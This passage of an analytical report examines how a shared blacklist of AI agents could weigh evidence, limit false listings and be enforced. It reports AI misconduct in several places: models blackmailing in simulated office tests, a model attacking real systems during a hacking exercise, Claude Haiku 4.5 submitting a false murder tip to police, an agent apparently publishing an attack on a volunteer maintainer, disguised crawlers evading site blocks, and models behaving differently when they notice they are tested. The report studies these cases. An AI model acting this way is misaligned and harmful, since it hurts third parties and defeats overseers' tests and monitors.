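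Test results are available before anyone is hurt, but a list based on them would bar much of the industry for conduct that occurred only in simulation. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested in Anthropic's simulated office, and other providers' models behaved similarly. It also isn't always clear what counts as misconduct in a test. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a test in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a safety problem after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. Read strictly, that is disobedience, though many people would want an employee to do the same.

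Tests can also miss the worst behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct as severe as the PyPI attack. When it later rebuilt a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models took harmful action only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

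Listing should depend on whether an agent's conduct reached someone who had not agreed to take part, even if it happened during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Results from a sealed simulation are better used as a reason to examine an agent more closely than as grounds for listing it.

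### Cloudflare's case against Perplexity

The most detailed public example of a network company investigating and then penalising an AI service dates from August 2025. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, sets out Cloudflare's evidence that the AI search company Perplexity was disguising its visits to websites that had refused it access.

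The investigation began with complaints from Cloudflare's customers. They had barred Perplexity in their robots.txt files and had also set up firewall rules against its two declared visitors, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Perplexity could apparently still get at their pages. Cloudflare confirmed that the firewall rules worked against the declared visitors, and then ran a test:

1. It bought several new web domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could easily have discovered.
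2. It barred all automated visitors in each domain's robots.txt file and blocked Perplexity's declared visitors at the firewall.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the domains, and received detailed answers about what was on them.

Cloudflare reported that when it blocked the declared visitor, a second one arrived that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. This visitor used network addresses outside Perplexity's published range and changed them when blocked. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to trace similar traffic across tens of thousands of domains. It estimated that there were 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised visitor too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and drew on other sources.

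Cloudflare put the same questions to ChatGPT for comparison. OpenAI's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the ban from that file but showed a block page, the crawler stopped again, and no undeclared crawler followed. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its allowlist and added a rule against the disguised traffic, available to all customers, including those on free plans.

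Perplexity rejected nearly all of this. Its *Agents or Bots?* (2025) argues that its assistant fetches a page only when a person's question requires it, and does not store the page or train on it, which would make the assistant closer to a web browser than to a crawler. Perplexity also attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers. It said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, or at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare had blamed on it. Perplexity added that Cloudflare had obscured its methods and would not answer questions about them.

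The test strongly supports the narrow claim that Perplexity's service obtained pages from sites that had refused it. The domains were new, so the details in the answers could hardly have come from anywhere else. Perplexity's reply does little to weaken this, because a few visits would have been enough to produce the answers, and its own figure allows for tens of thousands a day through BrowserBase. If those visits came through BrowserBase, Perplexity still got past the block through a contractor. Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare* also points out that Perplexity never explained the generic browser identity that appeared after a block.

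The daily total is much less certain. Cloudflare reached it by matching traffic patterns across other people's websites, and the test could not check those matches. BrowserBase serves many developers, and TollBit, which sells tools for managing AI traffic, says visits through such services look like those of an ordinary person using a Chromium browser. Cloudflare could easily have counted other companies' agents as Perplexity's. An outsider would need its matching method and some raw data to tell whether the total is right.

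The test also does not show that Perplexity was copying the web in bulk. Cloudflare prompted every fetch by asking a question, so the results fit Perplexity's description of user-driven visits. Cloudflare's traffic data for July 2025 show declared Perplexity-User visits rising and falling over each day, as they would if people's questions were driving them. The comparison with ChatGPT shows that a similar product can respect a refusal, but it is not evidence of what anyone at Perplexity intended.

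Perplexity has a serious argument that robots.txt should not bind an assistant acting for a person. It points out that Google lets visits triggered by users override the file. The argument is weaker when a site owner uses a firewall rule to block Perplexity-User by name. The owner has then plainly refused the assistant, and a person's request does not obviously entitle it to return while hiding its identity.

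On this evidence, a list keeper could fairly have listed Perplexity for evading explicit blocks, but should have left out the 3 to 6 million figure. It is unclear whether Cloudflare ever restored Perplexity to the allowlist, and neither company seems to have announced it. Cloudflare's documentation names Perplexity-User as an example of an AI assistant, but under the heading "Legacy categories", so the mention may predate the dispute.

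### How much each kind of evidence can prove

The table ranks four kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof logs | What the agent did, in what order and with which permissions | Whether the log is complete, and what happened outside it |
| A controlled test | That the agent behaves this way under known conditions | How often it does so in ordinary use |
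| Several independent reports | That unconnected people had a similar experience | Which agent was responsible, if they all relied on a name that anyone can copy |
| One complaint | That there is something to investigate | Almost everything else |

Logs come first because they can connect an instruction to an action and the action to its effect. Collecting them on a large scale is practical, since Uber's monitoring system reconstructs what agents did, and why, in more than 200,000 sessions a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). A tamper-proof log prevents anyone from altering an entry afterwards, but it will not show who approved a payment if the operator never recorded that. SAFE specifies nine categories of evidence to preserve, and TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* notes that an event that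 leaves no such evidence may never be recognised as an incident.

The larger difficulty is that the accused party usually holds the logs, and somebody has to search them. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Those transcripts included the fourth incident, which happened in January but which Anthropic found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first automated pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Few operators could afford such a search, and a list keeper couldn't run one on every accused agent.

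A model's explanation of its own conduct deserves less weight than the record of what it did. In July Anthropic suggested, based on its models' written reasoning, that they had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief, and it regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. One of its automated monitors made the same mistake when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, so the monitor missed the attack.

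A controlled test can be stronger evidence than logs if the main dispute is whether the agent will repeat the behaviour. Other people can also rerun the test. But it cannot prove that the agent was responsible for an earlier attack, since other agents might behave the same way.

Complaints from several people are much stronger evidence than a single complaint, provided they are independent. Suppose a tenth of accused agents are guilty, and a guilty agent is five times as likely to draw a complaint as an innocent one. One complaint raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 36%. Three independent complaints raise it to 93%, but three people repeating one rumour leave it at 36%. Shared errors can be hard to spot. A hundred websites might all report PerplexityBot because its name appears in their records, but Known Agents' *What is PerplexityBot?* warns that any bot can claim to be PerplexityBot.

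One complaint should lead only to an inquiry, while several independent reports could justify a short restriction. Press reports should count as complaints until someone traces them to a first-hand source. A reasonable minimum for a full listing would be logs or a repeatable test, backed by at least one record that the accuser does not control. Cloudflare's case against Perplexity came close to this standard, but the test records were Cloudflare's own.

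### A false murder tip

In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a website run by the Philadelphia police, had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area", although the website gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

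Claude's tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. The evidence is excellent because Anthropic had a record of Claude sending the tip and the police had their own record of receiving it.

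The case for listing is weaker. The tip did no known damage to the investigation, thanks to a spam filter, but a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person. Nobody had tricked the model, but much of the fault was Anthropic's, since it had run an agent on random live websites with a gap in its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats sensitive forms as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, and Fortune mentions another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Two such cases are a warning sign, but they don't establish a pattern.

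As with the Hugging Face breach, the fairest target for a listing would have been the developer's own test agents. But by the time Anthropic made the tip public, it had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so a listing would have had nothing left to block. A listing would make sense if Anthropic restored the access and the same thing happened again.

Test results would not have helped much either. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in 2025, it chose not to report full results from a set of tests for blackmail and other extreme misconduct. Anthropic explained that the model's output had often included remarks that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

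It is also doubtful whether SAFE would have required a report, because its main triggers concern computer security. Anyone may fill in a public tip form, so Claude did not enter a system without authorisation, and it disclosed nothing confidential. The same Anthropic report describes a case that fits SAFE much better, in which Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a script on a university's server to run commands there. A blacklist meant to protect police forces and other public bodies would also need a criterion for false statements.

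### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small performance improvement. Shambaugh turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

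The public record supports most of this. It shows that the account made the offer, Shambaugh closed it, and the account posted the link. Willison (2026) judged that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account seemed to be running on OpenClaw, partly because its profile was full of the crustacean emoji associated with that software. This is reasonable evidence that an agent was involved, but the agent may have decided to write the attack by itself, a person may have told it to, or a person may have written the post. The agent's instructions and logs would be the best evidence of which happened.

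In a follow-up post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh complained that the news site Ars Technica had attributed words to him that he never wrote. He guessed that the reporters had used an AI tool that could not open his blog and made up plausible quotations instead. A list keeper who relied on that article would have used invented quotations from the victim as evidence.

Shambaugh's project could fairly have blocked the account at once, since it had broken the project's rules and then attacked a volunteer. A shared listing would also require the post to go beyond harsh criticism into harassment or false claims of fact, because a list that punished criticism would soon attract people who wanted to silence their critics. The entry should name the account, or the operator if the logs showed that the operator had ordered the attack, but not OpenClaw. SAFE would probably not apply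 here either, because nobody broke into anything.

### What happens to voluntary reporting

The Philadelphia case depended on Anthropic coming forward. If a report could put its agents on a blacklist, a company in the same position would have a reason to keep quiet. It gains by reporting only when

*r* + *q*·*L* < *d*·*P*,

where *r* is the cost of filing the report, *q* is the chance that the report leads to a listing, and *L* is the loss from that listing. On the other side, *d* is the chance that somebody else uncovers the incident, and *P* is what the company loses if it is caught hiding it. Suppose a report costs $20,000 to prepare and has a 30% chance of leading to a listing that would cost $1 million. Reporting then costs $320,000 on average. If outsiders would discover one such incident in ten, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $3.2 million before honesty paid.

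Aviation dealt with this problem by protecting the people who report. According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, NASA holds the reports instead of the aviation regulator, and it removes names before anything enters the database. People who report also receive legal immunity from enforcement action. The system has received more than a million reports. SAFE borrows the idea of confidential reports and, according to the Linux Foundation, favours learning over blame. But Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, a promise that a company will not be penalised for what it discloses.

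SAFE's supporters expect companies to take part anyway, because security teams already share information about threats. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback". That may be true of the members, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by early August, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published long accounts of their own failures without any such protection, so fear of the consequences does not always prevent disclosure. But both companies are under intense public scrutiny, and a small provider whose incident went unnoticed has much less to gain from openness.

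It is probably best to keep the list separate from the confidential reporting system. The list keeper would not see confidential reports or be able to use them as evidence, but it could still act on complaints, tests and records from elsewhere. The separation would not be complete, because SAFE members would have to notify the organisations they had affected, and a victim could take that notice to the list keeper. Some information should get through this way, since a company should not be able to protect an agent that is still doing damage by being the first to report it. Deliberately hiding a serious incident could itself be a ground for listing the operator, which would give operators more reason to report.

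Separation would omit a few agents that deserve listing, because they would appear only in confidential reports. That tradeoff seems worthwhile. A blacklist based only on complaints would have missed the false tip, which the police found in their records only after Anthropic told them it was there.

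## How often would a list name the wrong agent?

A blacklist that relied on a single test would probably name far more harmless agents than dangerous ones, even if the test were good. Nobody has measured the error rate of a general list, because nobody runs one. The closest real figures may be those for Anthropic's account bans. The company reversed about 0.4% of the bans it issued in the first half of 2026, but 10.6% of the bans that people appealed. The true share of mistakes could lie anywhere between those figures, since many people never appeal. It could also lie outside them if Anthropic reverses some correct bans or rejects some valid appeals.

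### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a list keeper tests a million agents, of which 1,000 are reckless. The test catches 95% of the reckless agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag:

- 950 reckless agents (95% of 1,000)
- 9,990 harmless agents (1% of 999,000)

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or 8.7%, would be right. The test is still informative, because a flagged agent is about 87 times as likely to be reckless as one picked at random. But there are 999 harmless agents for every reckless one, so even a small error rate among the harmless agents produces about ten times as many false flags as correct ones.

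A million agents is a realistic number. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets alone had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. A 1% error rate isn't pessimistic. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for attacks on real systems, the first automated pass flagged 1.9% of them for review.

The least certain assumption is that one agent in 1,000 is reckless. If the true figure were one in 100, about 49% of the flags would be right. In Anthropic's first search, Claude had attacked real systems in roughly one test run in 23,500. If reckless agents were that rare, only about one flag in 250 would be right.

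A second test would greatly reduce the number of harmless agents listed. Suppose the list keeper retests the 10,940 flagged agents with a test that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. It would flag about 900 of the reckless agents and about 100 of the harmless ones, so 90% of the agents flagged twice would be reckless. However, requiring two flags would miss about 98 reckless agents, compared with 50 when only one is required.

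### When two tests make the same mistake

The jump to 90% depends on the tests failing for different reasons, which is hard to arrange. If both tests identify an agent by the name in a website's records, both will name the wrong agent when an impostor copies that name. Two AI monitors built on the same model may misread the same transcript. The table shows how the list changes when a shared cause makes the second test repeat some of the first test's false flags.

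| False flags repeated because of a shared cause | Harmless agents flagged twice | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,089 | 45% |
| 30% | 3,067 | 23% |
| All | 9,990 | 8% |

If just one false flag in ten had a cause that affected both tests, the list would be half as accurate. So a second test that works differently is more useful than a slightly better version of the first. For example, a list keeper that began with complaints from shops could then check the operator's logs or try to reproduce the behaviour.

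A service that combines several blacklists could easily lose the benefit of double-checking. Suppose each of ten lists wrongly names 0.1% of harmless agents, and the service refuses any agent that appears on any of them. If the lists make different mistakes, the service will refuse almost 1% of harmless agents, which is no better than the single test. It would refuse far fewer harmless agents if it only refused those on at least two lists, provided the lists don't copy from each other.

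### How sure should a list keeper be?

The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs, as it does when a company decides whether to report an incident. On average, a listing prevents *p*·*H* of harm and does (1 − *p*)·*C* of damage, where *p* is the probability that the agent is dangerous, *H* the harm that listing a dangerous agent prevents, and *C* the cost of listing a harmless one. It is therefore worthwhile when

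*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose an agent makes payments for small businesses. A permanent listing would ruin an honest operator, at a cost of $600,000, but would stop a dishonest one from stealing $200,000. The list keeper should therefore be at least 75% sure that the operator is dishonest before listing the agent. One flag from the test above falls far short of that, but two independent flags are enough.

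*H* covers only the harm that the listing prevents, which may be much less than the harm the agent could do. If half of the thefts would happen at services that ignore the list, *H* falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to 86%. A list that dishonest operators can easily evade therefore needs stronger evidence for each entry, because it prevents less harm to weigh against the damage it does to honest operators.

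A short suspension harms an honest operator far less than blacklisting does, so it can be reasonable on weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how quickly the agent would do damage.

| Decision | Cost to an honest operator | Theft prevented | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent listing | $600,000 | $200,000 | 75% |
| Three-day suspension, if a thief would take most of the money at once | $6,000 | $114,000 | 5% |
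| Three-day suspension, if the theft would be spread evenly over a year | $6,000 | $1,644 | 78% |

In the second row, one flag is enough to suspend the agent while the list keeper investigates. In the third row, three days of theft would do so little damage that the list keeper has little reason to suspend the agent before the investigation ends. Suspensions make most sense for agents that can do serious damage quickly, such as those that move money or run code on other people's servers.

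The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who lose may not be the ones who gain. On the assumptions in the second row, suspending all 10,940 flagged agents for three days would prevent about $108 million of theft. It would also cost 9,990 honest operators a total of about $60 million, and they would get little in return. A list keeper who thinks this is unfair could count each dollar lost by an honest operator as two. The threshold for a suspension would then rise from 5% to 9.5%, and a single flag would no longer be enough to justify one.

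A list keeper might also err in the other direction and list agents too readily. Its customers are the services that want protection, and they will notice a theft that the list failed to prevent but will rarely find out that an agent they refused was harmless. Unless somebody penalizes the list keeper for false listings, it has a commercial reason to treat *C* as close to zero and list agents on very little evidence.

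### Where false listings come from

Many false listings would come from *mistaken attribution*, where one agent is blamed for what another did. This can easily happen when agents share infrastructure, as in the dispute over how much of BrowserBase's traffic belonged to Perplexity. Payments can also be hard to attribute, even though each has a recipient and might seem easier to trace than web traffic. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found it hard to match payments to agents registered under ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent registries.

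Several agents can use the same wallet, and an agent can change its wallet. Some payments pass through a shared account that holds the money until the job is done. On one blockchain, Xiong and colleagues traced 669 ratings that cited a payment, and 668 of those payments had gone to the same shared account. If a defrauded customer reported that account and a list keeper listed it, the listing would affect every agent on the marketplace that uses it. The researchers could reliably match only payments that went straight to a wallet used by exactly one agent at the time.

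The registration record can mislead a list keeper too. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to other addresses, so blaming the first holder would mean blaming the distributor. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable tokens, so a new owner could inherit a listing for what the previous owner did.

*Impersonation* is deliberate. The simplest form is copying another agent's name, which signatures such as those in Web Bot Auth would largely prevent. An attacker would then have to steal the signing key. That is much harder, but the evidence against the victim would be much more convincing, because every forged request would carry a valid signature.

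A hijacked agent can be listed unfairly even when the logs are accurate. The agent did send the money or delete the files, but only because of a prompt injection. A second test that only confirms which agent acted would repeat the mistake. The list keeper would have to check what the agent had read beforehand, or run it again without the injected text.

Finally, people can make *false reports*. The accuser might be a rival or an unhappy customer, or might have misunderstood what happened. One person with many accounts is harder to deal with, because their complaints look independent, and independent complaints are strong evidence. The best measurements so far of how cheaply someone can do this come from the ERC-8004 registries.

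### What the agent registries show

Under ERC-8004, an agent's customers can publish ratings of it on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The standard bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but anyone else can do so without showing that they have used it. Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

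| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that wrote them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Suspect accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from suspect accounts | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers counted an account as suspect if the account that first sent it money had also funded other reviewers, directly or through a chain of accounts. This method could wrongly flag, for example, two strangers who first received money from the same cryptocurrency exchange. It would also miss anyone who funded each fake account separately. The percentages are therefore estimates of coordinated reviewing, and a list keeper should not treat every suspect account as a proven fake.

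The accounts' behavior makes coordination much more likely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three-quarters of that blockchain's total. On Base, somebody funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those accounts then did nothing more. Eighty real customers would be very unlikely to behave so uniformly.

One rating can be enough to ruin an agent's score. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the standard allows almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* with a single rating of

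(*n* + 1)·*t* − *n*·*m*.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero by posting one rating of about −155,000, which would typically cost less than six cents on any of the three blockchains.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would protect this agent fairly well, though not from a determined attacker. An attacker would need 171 ratings of zero, costing about 46 cents at Base's prices, to push its average below 90. Most agents would remain exposed, since the average rated agent on Base has only about four ratings. If those averaged 95, one zero would lower the score to 76. Using the median would help agents with many ratings, because an attacker would have to post about as many fake ratings as the agent already had, but five fake accounts would still be enough against an agent with four ratings.

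ERC-8004's designers intended each service to choose whose ratings to count, rather than rely on the plain average. They warned about fake reviewers in the specification and expected other systems to emerge that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these did not yet exist.

### Does fake praise tell us anything about false accusation?

The study is much better evidence of how cheap false accusations would be than of how common they are. On Ethereum, the suspect ratings were mostly favorable, and they raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered scores by 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference.

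The drop on BNB Smart Chain could have happened without anyone attacking these agents. The largest group of suspect accounts there gave a score of 70 in 73% of its ratings. Those scores would lower the overall rating of an agent that others had scored higher, but the pattern looks more like automated filler than sabotage.

Posting a fake rating of zero costs the same fraction of a cent as posting a fake 100. But while any operator can gain from praising its own agent, it gains from a false accusation only if it benefits from someone else's loss. False accusations would therefore probably be rarer than fake praise, but each could do more harm, because a blacklist can shut an agent out completely.

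Most agents would also have little recorded history to weigh against an accusation. On both Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, only about 5% of the registered agents in the study had any ratings. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which counted a larger set of registrations, found about one rating for every 20 identities on BNB Smart Chain. A list keeper who checked such a registry after a complaint might find no other evidence about the agent.

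Even honest ratings could get an agent wrongly listed, because reviewers use different scales. On Ethereum, most ratings labelled "reachable" are 1 for yes, but some reviewers used the same label for much higher scores. Another label appears to run from 0 to 5. A service that assumed every rating was out of 100 would read a "reachable" rating of 1 as 1% and a good mark of 4 as 4%, and could then refuse an agent that reviewers had rated well.

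Requiring reviewers to prove that they paid for the agent's work might not do much to prevent fake ratings. Only 0.6% of the ratings on Base came with a claimed proof of payment, and 92.6% of those came from suspect accounts, the same share as among ratings without one. This may be because people who run fake accounts can also pay their own agents.

Zhang and colleagues propose making accusations expensive instead. In their system, agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, like lines of credit. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, and a bad review uses up some of the trust along that path. An attacker who wants to damage honest agents with bad reviews must first buy from honest sellers and leave them good reviews. If chains of trust are limited to four links, each dollar spent this way can destroy at most three dollars' worth of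 trust between honest agents.

The researchers tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, and losses stayed within the limits they had calculated. A blacklist might use a similar rule, giving more weight to complaints from accusers who had spent real money with unrelated parties. This would not stop a wealthy rival, and it would give less weight to victims who had never bought anything, such as the volunteer whom an agent apparently attacked in a blog post.

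### How an error harms people once it is passed on

The U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned errors in matching people to a list, rather than errors in the list itself. The U.S. Treasury keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom it is generally unlawful to do business. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses a service that alerted them when a customer's name matched one on that list. Its software compared only first and last names, although thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone listed.

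In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in California. The dealership ran a credit check, and a salesman told him Nissan would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy the car in her own name, and Ramirez cancelled a trip to Mexico.

TransUnion had been warned in an earlier case, in which it had matched Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, to a Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. The jury added a handwritten note to its verdict urging the company to overhaul its practices. TransUnion began to require an exact match of first and last names and to describe matches as "potential", but it still did not compare birth dates. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in his Ramirez dissent that TransUnion could not confirm that even one of the alerts it had sold was accurate. Nearly every match on a name alone will be a coincidence, because hardly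 anyone who applies for a car loan is an international criminal.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such alerts. Over seven months, TransUnion sent the alerts on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in the company's internal files during that time. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

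The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could seek damages in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. It compared the other alerts to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was technically true, but the court found that calling someone a potential terrorist does much the same harm as calling them a terrorist. A blacklist that labelled agents "suspected" or "caution" would probably not protect them much either, if services still refused them.

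The dissenting judges thought it was wrong to treat the 6,332 as unharmed. They pointed out that TransUnion had passed on nearly a quarter of the alerts in just seven months, and that selling credit reports was its business. The risk would be much greater with a shared blacklist of AI agents. A person might apply for credit once a year, but a shopping agent could visit a hundred shops in a day, and each might check the list automatically. An entry would cause harm almost as soon as the list keeper published it, so the second test has to come before publication. Until then, the list keeper should keep an unconfirmed suspicion private, unless the danger is urgent enough for a suspension.

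TransUnion made its mistake about Ramirez after the Treasury had published its list, so a careful list keeper could not have prevented it. Similarly, a shop that checked agents against a blacklist by product name alone would turn away harmless ones even if the list were accurate. Checking a birth date would have cleared Sandra Cortez, and checking a signing key could clear an agent in the same way. A shop that has only a name should ask the agent for a signature before refusing it.

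## How would a listing be enforced, and where would enforcement fail?

A listing has an effect only when a service acts on it. Getting the list to services is fairly easy, but recognising a listed agent that looks like an ordinary customer is much harder. In 2026, both Amazon and the large US banks struggled to detect AI agents at all.

### From the list to a refusal

Suppose a list keeper decides to list a payment agent that stole from its customers. Four steps would follow:

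1. The list keeper adds an entry with the agent's identifier, the grounds and the date, then signs the whole list so that services can detect a forged copy.
2. Relying services either download the list at regular intervals or query the list keeper each time an agent arrives.
3. The agent presents an identity, ideally through a signed request of the kind that Web Bot Auth provides, and the service checks the signature.
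4. If the identity is on the list, the service refuses the agent, limits it (to reading pages, say) or challenges it (by asking the account holder to confirm a payment, for example).

The signature on the list stops anyone from slipping a rival's agent into it, but it doesn't stop an attacker from holding back updates. Someone who controls a shop's internet connection could keep sending the shop yesterday's list, which still has a valid signature. Each copy therefore needs an expiry time, so the shop can tell when its copy is too old to trust.

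Enforcement is weakest where it relies on the agent to identify itself, because a listed agent has no reason to present its listed identity. It can return under a new identity, or present none and pass for a person. If an online shop treats unidentified visitors as people, it will let listed agents through, but refusing those visitors would turn away real customers. The shop could let anyone read its pages and ask for an identity or a confirmation only before a payment.

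### Live queries or stored copies?

A shop that stores a copy of the blacklist can check an agent instantly, even when the list keeper is offline, but the copy can be out of date. If the shop refreshes its copy every 300 seconds, an agent that acts five times a second can take up to 1,500 actions after it is listed before the shop learns of the listing. The average would be about 750, since a listing is equally likely at any point between refreshes.

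A live query removes that gap but slows down every request a little. It also lets the list keeper see which agents visit which services, which is the kind of record that pairwise identifiers are meant to avoid. A shop that receives a million agent requests a day would also send a million queries, instead of downloading the list 288 times.

The service also needs a rule for when the list keeper doesn't answer. If it admits every agent, an attacker can suspend all listings at once by knocking the list keeper offline, but if it refuses every agent, the same attack stops all its business with agents.

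A stored copy of the list is good enough for page views, but a live query is worthwhile before a payment, a transfer or a request to run code. If one action in 50 is a payment, the stored copy could let through 30 payments from the listed agent. A live query before each payment would stop all 30, and the shop would send only one query for every 50 actions.

The refresh delay is small compared with the time it takes to decide on a listing. In the Hugging Face breach, ten days passed between the start of the intrusion and OpenAI finding evidence that its agents were involved. An agent acting five times a second would take 4.3 million actions in that time. Distributing the list faster mostly helps against agents that a list keeper has already identified.

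### Which company should do the blocking?

An agent that buys something depends on several companies, and any of them could refuse to serve it. They differ in how much of the agent's activity they can stop and in how much harm a mistaken refusal would do.

| Who blocks | What the block stops | What it misses | What happens if the listing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Visits to that site | Everything the agent does elsewhere | The agent loses one site and can usually try another |
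| Network company | Visits to every site that applies its rule | Sites on other networks, and agents that look like people | The agent loses much of the web at once, and site owners may never notice |
| Bank or payment firm | Purchases and transfers | Spam, harassment and hacking, which need no payment | A customer may be unable to pay a bill |
| Cloud host | Everything the agent does on that host's machines | Agents on home computers or with other hosts | The agent stops completely, perhaps along with other software in the same account |
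| Model provider | Every use of its models through the listed account | Agents on models that operators run themselves | All of the operator's products that need those models stop working |

The best place to block an agent depends on what it is doing. OpenAI could have stopped all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it was running them. A payment firm would have had nothing to refuse, since the agents were not buying anything. For a shopping agent that steals, a payment firm is a much better choice, because it can stop the theft at any shop that uses the firm.

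A block with a wider reach both prevents and causes more harm, so reach alone doesn't determine how much evidence it needs. In the earlier example of the payment agent, a dishonest operator would steal $200,000 and an honest one would lose $600,000 from a permanent listing. If the agent's business is spread evenly over 100 shops, one shop that refuses it avoids a $2,000 theft and costs an honest operator perhaps $1,000, so refusal is worthwhile once the shop is 33% sure of the accusation. A cloud host should be 75% sure before it shuts the agent down completely. The host needs more certainty because an honest operator can survive losing one shop but would go out of business if it lost all 100.

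One shop's refusal may not protect anyone else, since the thief can move to the next shop. A sensible compromise would let websites act on a short restriction but ask hosts and model providers to act only on a full listing with strong evidence. The entry should also state what it covers. Google's restrictions on people who had used OpenClaw affected other parts of some subscribers' Google accounts, and an error at any company that sells many services can easily spread this way.

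### The banks and United Airlines

Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), for Axios on 22 October, that agents had been operating inside customers' accounts at major US banks. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* mentions attempted transactions that breached the banks' policies.

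These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That denial may be compatible with the reports, because an agent that a customer has let in isn't necessarily rogue. It is also unclear how many agents got past the banks' new technical blocks and how many were there before the blocks existed. The older rule against sharing passwords clearly failed to keep agents out.

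United's block reaches further. The airline announced on 11 November that it would restrict agents on its own website and app, and also at the aggregators and travel agencies that sell its tickets. According to Smalley, it is changing its booking, ticketing and distribution policies to do this. A company that sells through partners needs some arrangement like this, because otherwise a refused agent can buy the same seat elsewhere. It is too early to tell how well it works.

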